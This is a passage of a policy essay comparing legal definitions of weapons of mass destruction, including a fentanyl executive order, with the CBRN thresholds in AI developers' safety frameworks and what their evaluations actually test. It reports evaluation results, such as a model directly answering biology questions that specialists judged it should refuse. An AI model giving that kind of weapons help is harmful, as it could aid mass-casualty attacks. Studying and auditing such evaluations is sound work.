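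The order does not specify which statutory definition it relies on. It cites section 282 of Title 10, which allows the military to help in emergencies involving weapons of mass destruction but does not define the term. Del Terzo and Dunne think section 2332a would probably supply the definition, since section 282 refers to it. They examine the chemical clause of section 2332a in detail.

Fentanyl easily meets several parts of the clause. It is a toxic chemical, and by their account its lethal dose is comparable to those of traditional nerve agents. The clause, like the order, includes precursors. It sets no minimum number of victims, so the size of a shipment would not matter.

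Fentanyl is hard to fit under this clause because the substance must be part of a "weapon" that someone designed or intended to cause death or serious injury. Traffickers sell fentanyl as a drug, and though they may be reckless about overdoses, they want their customers to survive and keep buying. The clause also refers to harm through "release, dissemination, or impact", which Del Terzo and Dunne take to mean spreading a chemical among the people present, as Aum Shinrikyo did with sarin in the Tokyo subway. Selling a pill to a willing buyer does not spread a chemical in this way.

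Their argument about intent is the strongest of these. The reading of "dissemination" is weaker, since in ordinary English one could say that a trafficker disseminates a drug. *Bond* would probably help a trafficker who faced this charge, because the justices considered what people ordinarily mean by a chemical weapon. But it would help less than it first appears, because Roberts relied heavily on the states' role in handling local crime, and drug trafficking has been a federal crime for decades.

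Experts whom Jacobson interviewed disagreed about the designation. Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution found it plausible, because the number of deaths was staggering and many victims did not know they had taken the drug. Mark Cancian of the Center for Strategic and International Studies called it "a stretch" and said that Congress had been thinking about terrorist groups when it passed the law. The surveillance statute gives Cancian some support. In 2024 Congress added trafficking in drugs "driving overdose deaths" to the subjects of foreign intelligence, in a separate paragraph from weapons of mass destruction. The support is weak because the new paragraph also covers cocaine and other drugs that nobody had proposed to call weapons.

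A president cannot amend a statute by executive order. Prosecutors who charged a trafficker under section 2332a would still have to prove every element of the offence, and a judge could reject their reading of the statute. When Del Terzo and Dunne wrote, eight days after the order, it was unclear whether any prosecutor would bring such a charge. H.R. 128, a House bill that Lauren Boebert introduced earlier in 2025, would define fentanyl as a weapon of mass destruction for the purposes of the Homeland Security Act. Del Terzo and Dunne take the bill as a further sign that existing law does not define it that way.

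The label could still have practical effects. The president can tell agencies to treat fentanyl as a weapon of mass destruction when they set priorities and allocate staff. If courts accepted that trafficking was an offence under section 2332a, the government could permanently seize property connected with it by proving its case on the balance of probabilities rather than beyond reasonable doubt. The order could also give the government a way to use soldiers against drug networks inside the United States.

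### Many separate deaths and one mass-casualty event

Fentanyl kills far more Americans than any chemical attack has. Del Terzo and Dunne cite an official estimate of 72,776 deaths from synthetic opioids, mainly fentanyl, in 2023. Jacobson gives a figure of about 42,000 for the twelve months to April 2025 and rejects Trump's claim of up to 300,000 a year as exaggerated. In the Drug Enforcement Administration's *Fentanyl Designated a Weapon of Mass Destruction*, the agency's head, Terrance Cole, called fentanyl "a mass-casualty threat, not a routine narcotics case".

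Either figure is a "significant number of people". But sections 2302 and 1801(p) apply that phrase to what a weapon can do, and no single sale of fentanyl kills thousands. The deaths come from millions of transactions, mostly in quantities for one person. Del Terzo and Dunne compare fentanyl to handguns, which people use in a very large number of killings each year, though no one classes them as weapons of mass destruction.

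A dose of fentanyl kills only if it gets into someone's body, and a wrapped kilogram in the boot of a car has no means of delivering its doses to a crowd. Supporters of the designation can argue that these two statutes require only capability, and that a large shipment could in theory kill as many people as live in a city, since one kilogram contains about 500,000 lethal doses. But if the number of doses were enough, a warehouse of pesticide would also be a weapon of mass destruction.

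Fentanyl-like drugs can become weapons when someone adds a way of spreading them. In 2002 Russian forces released an aerosol of a fentanyl derivative into a Moscow theatre where Chechen gunmen were holding hostages, killing more than 100 people. Trump's order mentions the risk of "concentrated, large-scale terror attacks" with the drug. Section 2332a would already cover such an attack, so the designation adds least when fentanyl is used like a chemical weapon.

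Whether many deaths come from a single event also matters in practice. A mass-casualty attack usually depends on one person or group succeeding at a difficult task, so stopping them prevents all of the deaths. The opioid trade has thousands of participants, and if police arrest one dealer, his customers can usually find another. Capability thresholds are better suited to mass-casualty attacks because testers can assess whether a model would get a particular attacker past a particular obstacle. They have no comparable way to measure how a slightly more efficient drug trade would change deaths across a country.

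A harm floor based only on a number of deaths does not make this distinction. A model that gave a little help to many drug dealers might eventually contribute to more than 1,000 deaths, and so might a model that gave good advice to many dangerous drivers. O'Hanlon's point about the scale of the loss still holds, since a death from an overdose is as serious as a death from sarin. That is a reason to protect people from both, though not necessarily with the same rule. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI models, avoids this problem by requiring that the deaths or damage come from a single incident.

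### "CBRN weapon" without a definition

A developer that writes "CBRN weapon" in a safety policy avoids some of these disputes. The term includes radiological weapons, which section 2902 leaves out, and excludes ordinary explosives, which section 2332a covers. It is still unclear whether poison for one person is a chemical weapon, or whether a weapon must be able to kill many people to qualify.

Legislators can leave such questions open because a court will eventually answer them, after hearing both sides and the facts of a real case. A company usually interprets its own voluntary policy without a judge, often just before a release, when a broad reading could delay the product. Even honest staff may choose the reading under which the model passes.

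Suppose that Alder, the hypothetical developer, has promised to withhold any model that gives novices significant help with "CBRN weapons". Its tester finds that a new model gives useful advice on poisoning one person, producing an illicit opioid more cheaply, and releasing a toxic gas in a crowded building. The gas attack counts under all four statutes. The poisoning counts under the literal text of section 229, but probably not under the Supreme Court's reading in *Bond*. It also doesn't count under any definition that requires a significant number of victims. The opioid is a weapon of mass destruction according to the president, but probably not under the criminal code. Alder could therefore honestly report one, two or three breaches of its promise, depending on the definition it used.

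Citing a statute would help if Alder picked the right one. Section 2332a would be a poor choice for a policy about catastrophe because it includes grenades and single poisonings. Its chemical clause also depends on what someone designed or intended the weapon to do, which a tester cannot observe before there is an attacker. Section 1801(p) suits testing better because a weapon can meet its definition through capability alone. The Defense Department's 2009 wording has the same advantage and starts from the CBRN list that Alder already uses.

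Alder would still need to replace "mass casualties" with a number and say whether the casualties must come from one event. If it chose 100 deaths in a single attack, the poisoning and the opioid would not meet this threshold, though Alder could still forbid help with them under its ordinary rules on crime. The tester could then focus on whether the advice about toxic gas would enable a novice to kill that many people.

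## The case for biological and chemical thresholds only

Alder could also fix its promise by shortening the list of weapons. Under the narrowest of the three main positions, a threshold should cover only weapons that could cause severe harm and with which a model could plausibly give measurable help. Proponents argue that only biological and chemical weapons currently meet these criteria.

A threshold is useful only if somebody can tell when a model has crossed it. If no test can show that, the developer will either never act or act on every model it builds. Naming a weapon in a policy without such a test protects nobody, and may do harm if readers assume that someone is checking.

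Covering more classes of weapon also costs more. Each class needs its own specialists, threat model, tasks and filters, as Alder's tester found when the term changed from "biological" to "radiological". If a company spends part of a fixed safety budget on a poor nuclear test, it has less left for a good biological one.

Proponents of this view put biological weapons first because skill is a large part of the difficulty of making them, testers can measure how much a model helps with that skill, and a single successful attack could start an epidemic. Chemical weapons usually have less potential for harm but also require laboratory skill, whereas the main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is obtaining fissile material.

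*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on a proposed US federal framework for AI, supports part of this argument. The institute points out that CBRN capability has no agreed evaluation methods, and that under the proposal a government body would develop them later with the firms it was evaluating. But this criticism also applies to biological and chemical tests, so anyone defending the narrow list has to show that those tests are good enough to act on.

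### How OpenAI sorts risks

The fullest statement of this position is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe harm from its most capable models. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, divides risks into Tracked Categories and Research Categories. OpenAI measures tracked risks at each major release and prepares safeguards against them in advance. The Research Categories cover risks that could become severe but do not yet qualify for tracking.

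A risk must meet five criteria to become a Tracked Category:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal path from advanced AI to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could reach thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- **Net new:** the same actor could not have caused the harm at that scale or cost with older tools, such as those of 2021.
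- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to stop it from following.

The three areas that qualified were biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI's list is therefore narrow only in which CBRN weapons it covers. OpenAI used the same criteria to exclude nuclear weapons and include cyberattacks, which fall outside CBRN.

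The criteria also tend to exclude harms that build up slowly. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework because it did not fit the criteria, and argued that many of persuasion's risks need society-wide remedies. Overdose deaths spread over millions of drug sales would probably fail the last criterion too.

Four of the criteria describe the danger itself, but measurability depends on what testers know how to do. A risk can be large even if nobody has a good way to measure it. Most of the argument over the narrow list is about whether poor measurability alone should keep a weapon off it.

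### The High and Critical levels

For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches OpenAI's High level if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. This assistance is measured against what novices could do with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. OpenAI expects a model at this level to make attacks by terrorists and other non-state groups more likely and more frequent. It promises to add safeguards against misuse before releasing such a model, and to protect the model from theft.

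A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new agent in the most serious class recognised by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It also reaches that level if, once connected to tools and equipment, it can complete the whole process of engineering or synthesising a biological threat without a human. OpenAI thinks a threat of this severity could kill millions of people, and says it would halt further development of such a model until it had worked out adequate safeguards.

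Chemical weapons have an uncertain place in this scheme. The automated route to Critical mentions only biological threats, as does the example for the other route. In a footnote, OpenAI promises safeguards against both kinds of weapon but gives priority to biological tests and uses their results as indicators for the whole category. A chemical threat can therefore be on the list without its own test. OpenAI gives biology priority because biological weapons could do more harm. That explains why it would test biology first, but not why a score in biology should predict skill in chemistry. If measurability decides what belongs on the list, the argument may support a threshold for biology alone.

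OpenAI's automated tests for biology cover five stages, from the first idea to the release of a biological agent, and include questions about laboratory work that has gone wrong. Slower studies, such as expert reviews and laboratory trials, can then check their results. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the policy, describes the Tracked Categories as areas with "mature evaluations". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, notes that the policy contains little about the tests, so readers must look for them in the reports that accompany each model.

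### Why OpenAI stopped tracking nuclear and radiological risks

The beta version of OpenAI's framework tracked all four CBRN classes as a single category. Version 2 moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to the Research Categories. OpenAI explained that basic information about nuclear weapon design is public, but making a working weapon requires considerable, classified expertise as well as fissile material and specialised equipment. The company concluded that, because of the secrecy and resources involved, nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

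OpenAI did not specify which of its five criteria nuclear weapons failed, but it can hardly have been severity. The remarks about secrecy suggest that the risk was not measurable, and those about material suggest that it was not very plausible. If secrecy is the obstacle, a government laboratory with the right clearances could run the test, and nuclear weapons could return to the list. But even a perfect test of a model's knowledge might matter little if the main obstacle is getting uranium.

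Neither reason works well for radiological weapons. A dirty bomb needs no classified design, and its material is easier to get. OpenAI calls the radiological risk "related but distinct" and adds only that its nuclear research informs its radiological work. It gives nuclear risks priority in research because it expects them to be much more severe. A better reason to leave radiological weapons out would be that they are unlikely to kill thousands of people. OpenAI does not make that argument outright, and evidence that models can help plan such attacks would not refute it.

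OpenAI has kept to the same division since. In May 2026, it published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets new legal requirements, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The *Frontier Governance Framework* lists all four CBRN classes among the risks it addresses under California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. But its two higher risk tiers repeat the High and Critical wording, which covers only biological and chemical threats. Its reasons for treating nuclear weapons differently are almost the same as in 2025.

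In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. The reasons it gave in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) concern monitoring, alignment and cyberattacks by its own models, and it did not mention nuclear or radiological weapons. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, it still used the existing framework to rate its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity.

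### Anthropic's change of scope

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) applied the same thresholds to all four classes. A model reached the lower one, CBRN-3, if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to create or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them. It reached the higher one, CBRN-4, if it could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Anthropic said it chose its priorities after commissioning research and consulting specialists, forecasters and other companies, but it did not explain why it included each class.

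Version 3 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced the CBRN thresholds with thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports that Anthropic still commits to at least its "ASL-3" safeguards at these thresholds, whatever its competitors do. These safeguards include automated filters, limits on access and security controls.

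In announcing the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for it. Test results had left the company unsure whether models had crossed its thresholds, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could meet some of the higher safeguards alone. None of these explains why the policy should stop covering radiological and nuclear weapons but still cover chemical and biological ones. In its public log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) calls version 3 a comprehensive rewrite and again gives no reason for the narrower scope.

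One likely explanation is that Anthropic's practice was already narrower than its policy's wording. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) described the safeguards as protection against misuse of CBRN capabilities, but nine months later Anthropic described the same standard as primarily about chemical and biological weapons. If that had been true all along, the new thresholds made the policy more accurate without reducing what the company did, though readers of the 2025 policy would have had no way of knowing that the practice was narrower.

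Anthropic revised the wording again in version 3.3, on 26 May 2026. It said the change to CB-2, the upper threshold, which covers novel chemical and biological weapons, was meant "to better track the threat model of concern". ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database of company policies, compares the two versions. The earlier one referred to helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under the later one, a model reaches the threshold only if it can stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon.

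Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but the new condition looks harder for a model to meet, since a model could greatly help an expert team without being able to replace its best scientist. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by 8 July.

| Policy | Classes with a capability threshold | Reason given for leaving out the rest |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, beta version | All four | None left out |
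| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical | Nuclear expertise is classified and materials are hard to get; almost nothing specific to radiological weapons |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | All four | None left out |
| Anthropic, version 3, 2026 | Chemical and biological | None in the announcement or the log of changes |

Anthropic's account of its biological tests complicates the argument from measurement. By February 2026, its models passed most of the tests that the company could run quickly. Anthropic could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a trial ends.

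Biological ability is therefore measurable only in a limited sense. The tests could rule out dangerous ability in a weak model, and once they no longer could, Anthropic added safeguards as a precaution. A defender of the narrow list can fairly say that a test that reliably rules out danger in weak models is better than no test. But this is a lower standard than OpenAI's criterion, which requires tests that closely track the potential for severe harm. A nuclear or radiological test that met the lower standard might be easier to build than defenders of the narrow list assume.

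### The Frontier Model Forum's core threshold

In its May 2025 brief on biology, the Frontier Model Forum singled out one core threshold: whether a model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. It chose this threshold mainly because its members had already converged on it, with slight variations, in their published policies. Discussions with academics, officials and other biosafety specialists suggested wider agreement.

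The choice also had a practical basis. The Frontier Model Forum listed tasks that testers can examine one at a time, such as troubleshooting laboratory protocols or helping someone acquire equipment, and matched them with test methods. It recommended combining several kinds of evidence because no single result is likely to be decisive. It also warned that information alone may not be enough for a novice, who would still need a laboratory and dangerous materials. It therefore wanted companies to treat the threshold mainly as a signal to investigate further or add safeguards.

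This agreement gives the narrow position less support than it might seem to. The brief was limited to biology, so its omission of nuclear weapons does not imply that they matter less. The core threshold also leaves out chemical weapons. The six companies whose thresholds the Frontier Model Forum reproduced agreed that biology should be covered, but Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft worded theirs for CBRN weapons as a whole. Meta and OpenAI referred to biological and chemical threats, and Google DeepMind referred to helping a poorly resourced actor cause a mass casualty event.

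### Comparison with the treaties

Governments banned biological and chemical weapons in separate conventions, two decades apart, and only the chemical one has an inspectorate. OpenAI puts both kinds of weapon in one category with one set of levels, although the treaties don't require this.

One reason to pair biological and chemical weapons is that both sciences have many peaceful uses, so a developer faces the same difficulty in limiting a model's help with either. A joint category also avoids having to decide whether the biological or the chemical threshold applies to ricin. The disadvantage is that developers may substitute tests of one class for tests of the other, even though a model that passes one set could still fail the other.

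A list limited to biological and chemical weapons differs more sharply from UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which includes nuclear weapons. The Council told states to keep weapons and materials away from private groups, and states can guard uranium whether or not anyone can measure how much information about it a language model can provide. A developer has fewer means than a state, so it can reasonably choose a different list, but it cannot cite the treaties as support for that choice.

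### Risks that nobody is measuring

Critics of a short list can object that a neglected risk may grow unnoticed. Suppose Alder copies OpenAI's list and tests each new model only for help with pathogens. Its next model is no better at biology but much better at planning long projects, which might matter more to someone trying to get radioactive material. The biology scores do not change, so Alder releases the model with the same safeguards. It would learn about the problem only if outside researchers pointed it out.

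OpenAI still promises to develop threat models and better measurements for risks in a Research Category, to review those risks periodically, and to publish summaries where it can. If a model became able to help with nuclear or radiological threats, OpenAI suggests strengthening safeguards in consultation with the US government. Meanwhile, it trains its models to refuse high-risk requests about building weapons and checks that they do.

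This answer is only partly convincing. OpenAI has not tied the periodic reviews to the release of particular models, so a dangerous model could come out between reviews. A refusal test also does not measure how much help a model could give a user who found a way around its refusals.

A better reply from defenders of the narrow list is that naming a risk does not ensure that anyone monitors it. For example, OpenAI lists nuclear and radiological weapons in its legal framework but has set no higher tier for either. Adding two words to Alder's promise would not have caught its new model unless Alder also paid for a test.

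But a developer can monitor a risk without setting a full threshold for it. Alder could put a short set of questions about radiological planning to every new model and call in specialists if the answers improved sharply. That would cost far less than a laboratory study, and Alder would not have to withhold a model because of a crude test. The objection is therefore much weaker against a company that keeps a rough check in place than against one that stops measuring a class of weapon altogether.

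### Companies that write their own lists

The companies bound by these thresholds also decide which weapons the thresholds cover. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that the company's leadership can accept or reject. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee the company's decisions. All of these people belong to the organisation that plans to release the product.

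The measurability criterion makes this conflict of interest worse. A company that never pays for a good radiological test can truthfully say that no good test exists, and give that as its reason for leaving the weapon out. An honest company could publish the same explanation. There is no evidence that OpenAI was evasive in this way, and governments imposed secrecy around nuclear weapons long before language models existed.

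A longer list would not solve the problem, because the same company would still write the tests and interpret the results. Outside scrutiny would help more. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are separate from the company's management, has been able to request an external review of the company's risk reports, and Anthropic gave it the power to approve the reviewers. Such a review can test Anthropic's reasoning about the risks in a report, but it may never cover a weapon that the policy no longer names.

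Governments could draw up the list instead, though the Institute for Security and Technology's complaint about the federal proposal suggests that officials would still depend on the companies for the tests. A more modest rule would require a company to publish its reasons whenever it removes a class of weapon, and to say what evidence would bring that class back. OpenAI's explanation for nuclear weapons partly meets this rule, but Anthropic's announcement of version 3 does not meet it for either class the company removed from its thresholds.

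## The case for covering all four classes

Anthropic and OpenAI no longer set thresholds for nuclear and radiological weapons, but Google and Amazon still do. Defenders of the four-class list can agree that nuclear and radiological risks are harder to test than biological ones. They conclude that developers should build better tests and keep every class on the list in the meantime.

### Reasons to keep all four classes

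A model that learns to plan long projects, find suppliers and correct technical mistakes in one branch of science can do the same in others. According to Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), assessing severe risks requires testing abilities that cut across subjects, such as reasoning, tool use and scientific understanding. The Frontier Model Forum contrasts AI with nuclear power, which has a clearly defined use, and argues that developers of a general-purpose technology must anticipate a far broader range of risks. If a model's skills are general, a developer that wants to leave out a class of weapon should have to explain why those skills would be useless for it.

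Nuclear weapons also do the most harm, so omitting them from a policy about catastrophe seems odd. A tiny increase in the chance of a nuclear attack can matter as much as a large increase in the chance of a smaller attack. If a model raised the yearly chance of a nuclear attack that kills 100,000 people by one in 100,000, it would add one expected death a year. A model that raised the yearly chance of a chemical attack that kills 100 people by one in 100 would add the same number. The Frontier Model Forum accepts this reasoning in principle. It considers some risks catastrophic enough to justify including unlikely scenarios, though it warns developers against becoming too speculative.

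The arithmetic shows that low probability alone is a poor reason to leave nuclear weapons out. It does not show that any model has made an attack more likely, because nobody has the data to detect an increase of one in 100,000. It also gives little support for including radiological weapons, where the case depends more on easier access to material.

A third, legal argument is that a developer that uses the same list as governments can draw on existing international laws and on the specialists who apply them. The UN's 1948 definition includes all four classes, and the Frontier Model Forum points out that countries generally acknowledge the risks covered by AI safety policies and that international laws and norms may already address them.

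Finally, a class left off the list may get no attention. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria. Most companies scored close to zero for commitments to look for risks they had not already identified, because their policies concentrated on preset categories such as CBRN and cyberattacks. A general search for new dangers is therefore unlikely to pick up a class that has been dropped from the list. The paper scored what companies promise, so some may look more widely in practice. The argument also assumes that companies check the classes they list.

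### The Google and Amazon thresholds

Google defines CBRN risk as the risk that a model assists in developing, preparing or carrying out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat. Version 3.1 of its framework, from April 2026, has two levels for this risk. A model reaches the upper one, the Critical Capability Level, if it gives "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios" and the result is "additional expected harm at severe scale". It reaches the lower one, the Tracked Capability Level, if the uplift creates a material risk of attacks that could do "significant but not severe harm". Google reviews the remaining risk before releasing a model at either level. Only the upper level also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the company has made the risk acceptably low.

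Google refers to expected harm, so it counts a small chance of a very large attack, as the argument about nuclear weapons requires. But it does not quantify "severe" or "significant". Stelling and colleagues found such undefined terms throughout the industry, and every company they reviewed scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate.

The reference scenarios, which are the attacks for which Google considers uplift, affect the threshold's scope even more, but the framework does not describe them. If they were all biological, a model that gave dangerous help with radiological attacks could stay below both levels. Google says it has developed scenarios for each of its risk domains, but it counts CBRN as a single domain, so readers cannot tell which classes the scenarios cover.

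Google's baseline is a world without generative AI. But when Google decides whether to release a model that has reached a capability level, it can consider that other public models have similar abilities and weaker safeguards. "Risk creep" could therefore enter at that later step, even though the baseline is fixed.

Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework has a single CBRN threshold. A model crosses it by offering "expert-level, interactive instruction" that gives material uplift and would enable a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon".

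| Part | Google, upper level | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon class | Any CBRN threat, in reference scenarios | Any CBRN weapon |
| Actor | People with low to medium resources | Someone who is not an expert in the subject |
| Kind of help | Uplift in developing, preparing or carrying out an attack | Expert-level instruction that gives material uplift in producing and deploying a weapon |
| Baseline | No generative AI | Other public research and tools, such as internet search |
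| Harm floor | "Severe scale", with no number | None |

Google defines the attacker by resources and Amazon by knowledge, so a trained biochemist with a small budget counts under Google's definition but not Amazon's. Amazon's threshold also includes the word "reliably", so a model that gave a novice a one-in-ten chance of success might not meet it, even though it could greatly increase expected harm. But Amazon sets no minimum level of harm. Read literally, its threshold might cover a poison for a single victim, which is the problem the Supreme Court faced in *Bond*.

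Amazon's wording also suits some classes better than others because it refers to producing weapons. A novice with perfect instructions would still lack the material for a nuclear weapon, and smuggling a stolen one would not count as production. So hardly any model could cross Amazon's threshold by helping with nuclear weapons. Google's wording covers preparing and carrying out an attack, so it could include help with a stolen weapon.

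### European and Chinese lists

The four-class list has official backing in Europe. Developers can use the European Union's code for general-purpose AI (GPAI) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk as one of four specified risks. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers must always assess all four specified risks, whatever other risks they identify.

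The CBRN entry goes beyond misuse because it covers accidents as well as attacks. It would apply, for example, to a model that vented toxic gas from a chemical plant by mistake. It also includes significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors, or significantly increasing the impact they could have, at any stage from the design of a weapon to its use. The entry sets no baseline and no minimum level of harm, and companies define their own risk tiers. A separate list of model capabilities adds "other such weapon acquisition or proliferation capabilities" to CBRN, so the drafters did not treat the four classes as a closed list.

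Because the code treats CBRN as one risk, a company could follow its testing rules without examining every class. The code requires evaluation teams to have expertise relevant to the risk and suggests a relevant doctorate as one qualification. Read literally, this would let a company staff its whole CBRN evaluation with virologists, although the code also asks for "multi-disciplinary understanding".

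A company can also do without outside evaluators if its new model is at least as safe as an earlier one. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on relevant short benchmarks. If those benchmarks cover only biology and chemistry, a model that has become better at planning a radiological attack could still meet this condition. The code also requires that the company know of no difference between the models that is likely to raise the risk materially, but a company that has never tested radiological planning may not know of one.

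Chinese officials use a different list. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) quotes a warning in version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework about losing control over knowledge and capabilities of "nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons". China Daily reports the same list and says part of the reason is that training data may include basic knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The first version already included a rule against training models on sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024). None of these accounts mentions radiological weapons.

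Like UN Security Council Resolution 1540, the Chinese list includes a means of delivery and omits radiological weapons. The argument from a shared legal vocabulary is therefore good for nuclear weapons, which are on all these lists, but weaker for radiological ones.

### What companies test under the CBRN label

Many AI companies' lists cover fewer than four classes. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared eight companies and found that five had published safety frameworks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind listed all four classes, while OpenAI, Meta and xAI concentrated on biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic narrowed its list three months later. Unless Meta or xAI has since widened its policy, Google DeepMind is the only one of the five that still sets thresholds for all four classes.

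Even a company whose threshold covers all four classes may test mostly biology. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) applies Amazon's CBRN threshold to that model. The evaluation used three automated benchmarks on biology and one on chemistry, and about 84% of the questions were biological. The paper mentions radiochemical separation, which could matter for nuclear or radiological weapons, among the topics in the multiple-choice tests, but reports no separate score for it.

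Nemesys Insights, an outside evaluator, then put 120 questions to Nova Premier, half on synthetic biology and half on microbiology and delivery systems. The model answered 78 directly, including 44 that specialists thought it should definitely have refused. Three specialists scored each response, and the direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that the model had an ability that was necessary, but not sufficient, to cross the threshold for biological threats. Krishna and colleagues still reported that Nova Premier was within the safety threshold for CBRN as a whole.

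Six months later, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) reported a newer model's results on four biology benchmarks and two chemistry benchmarks. On one of the harder tests, about solving problems in virology laboratories, the model scored 29%, while expert virologists with internet access average 22.1%. Amazon also commissioned an uplift study of all four classes, which found meaningful uplift in planning radiological attacks.

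| Class | Nova Premier, 2025 | Nova 2.0 Lite, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | Three benchmarks and a specialist review | Four benchmarks and an uplift study |
| Chemical | One benchmark | Two benchmarks and an uplift study |
| Radiological | No separate result | Uplift study |
| Nuclear | No separate result | Uplift study |

The radiological finding is the best practical evidence for covering all four classes. None of the six benchmarks tested for radiological uplift, and a company that studied only biological and chemical weapons would have missed it. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and monitoring for radiological topics. How dangerous the uplift was depends on whether a better plan would help an attacker get radioactive material.

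The CBRN section of *Apertus 1.5* also left out two of the four classes. Of these three reports, only the one on Nova 2.0 Lite gives results for all four. The reports come from two developers, while METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with safety policies, so they cannot show what is usual. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many companies test every class they name.

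### Separate levels within one list

When a company reports that a model is below its CBRN threshold, readers will probably assume that it has similar evidence for each class. For Nova Premier, that conclusion rested on a specialist review of biology, a single chemistry benchmark and almost nothing on radiological or nuclear weapons. An official who saw only the conclusion could easily think that someone had checked whether the model would help with a nuclear weapon. A threshold covering only biological and chemical weapons does not create that impression. Critics of the four-class list can therefore argue that it is more misleading than a short one, because it makes untested classes look safe.

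A single threshold can also make a worrying result hard to interpret. Amazon's threshold refers to "a CBRN weapon", so a model that met the conditions for any one class would cross it. Krishna and colleagues report that Nova 2.0 Lite was below the "overall" threshold and below the threshold for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. But they don't say whether it was below the threshold for radiological weapons, the class in which they report meaningful uplift. It may well have been, but readers have to infer that.

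Defenders of the longer list can reply that the problem is the single threshold, and that a company could set a separate threshold for each class. Developers already divide CBRN in other ways. Google's two levels differ by the size of the harm, and Anthropic's 2025 levels differed by actor. Neither company set separate levels for biological and radiological weapons. Google's lower level might suit many radiological attacks, which would do significant harm without reaching a severe scale, but Google does not assign any class to that level.

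The two Nova reports give some support to testing each class separately. Nova 2.0 Lite did better than Nova Premier on multiple-choice questions about hazardous chemistry (71% against 66%) but slightly worse on those about hazardous biology (82% against 84%). These differences are small and may be partly chance. Still, if biology and chemistry scores can move in opposite directions, a biology score is a doubtful guide to nuclear or radiological ability.

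Alder, the hypothetical developer, could rewrite its promise to cover all four classes. It would keep its laboratory task for biological weapons and withhold any model that gave novices significant help. It would add a similar rule and a separate laboratory task for chemical weapons. For radiological weapons, specialists would grade written plans, and a marked improvement would lead to stronger filters and an outside review. Alder has no staff with clearance to study nuclear weapons, so it would publish "not tested" for that class and ask a government laboratory for help. Readers could then see how much evidence Alder had for each class.

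Four sets of tests would cost more than one, and Alder could leave "not tested" in place for years. But customers and regulators would know about the gap and could press Alder to close it. In practice, this arrangement is close to a narrow list with a rough check on the remaining classes. The main difference is that Alder would have to admit, with each new model, that it had not tested for nuclear weapons, whereas a company with a narrow list would not have to mention them.

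## The case for defining by scale of harm

A company that tests all four CBRN classes and acknowledges the gaps in its testing can still miss an attack that involves none of them. Supporters of the widest position would therefore define catastrophic misuse by a minimum level of harm, whatever the means used to cause it. Governments fear pathogens and nerve agents because these can kill so many people, so on this view a list of weapons is only a proxy for the large-scale harm everyone wants to prevent.

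If hackers took over a chemical plant and released chlorine over a town, lawyers could disagree about whether it was a chemical attack or a cyberattack. The answer matters if catastrophic misuse is defined by type of attack, because a developer may have tested its model for help with one and not the other. A threshold of 100 deaths covers any release that kills at least that many people, whichever it is called. It also excludes small cases that a list of attack types can include, such as Carol Anne Bond's attempt to injure her friend with toxic chemicals.

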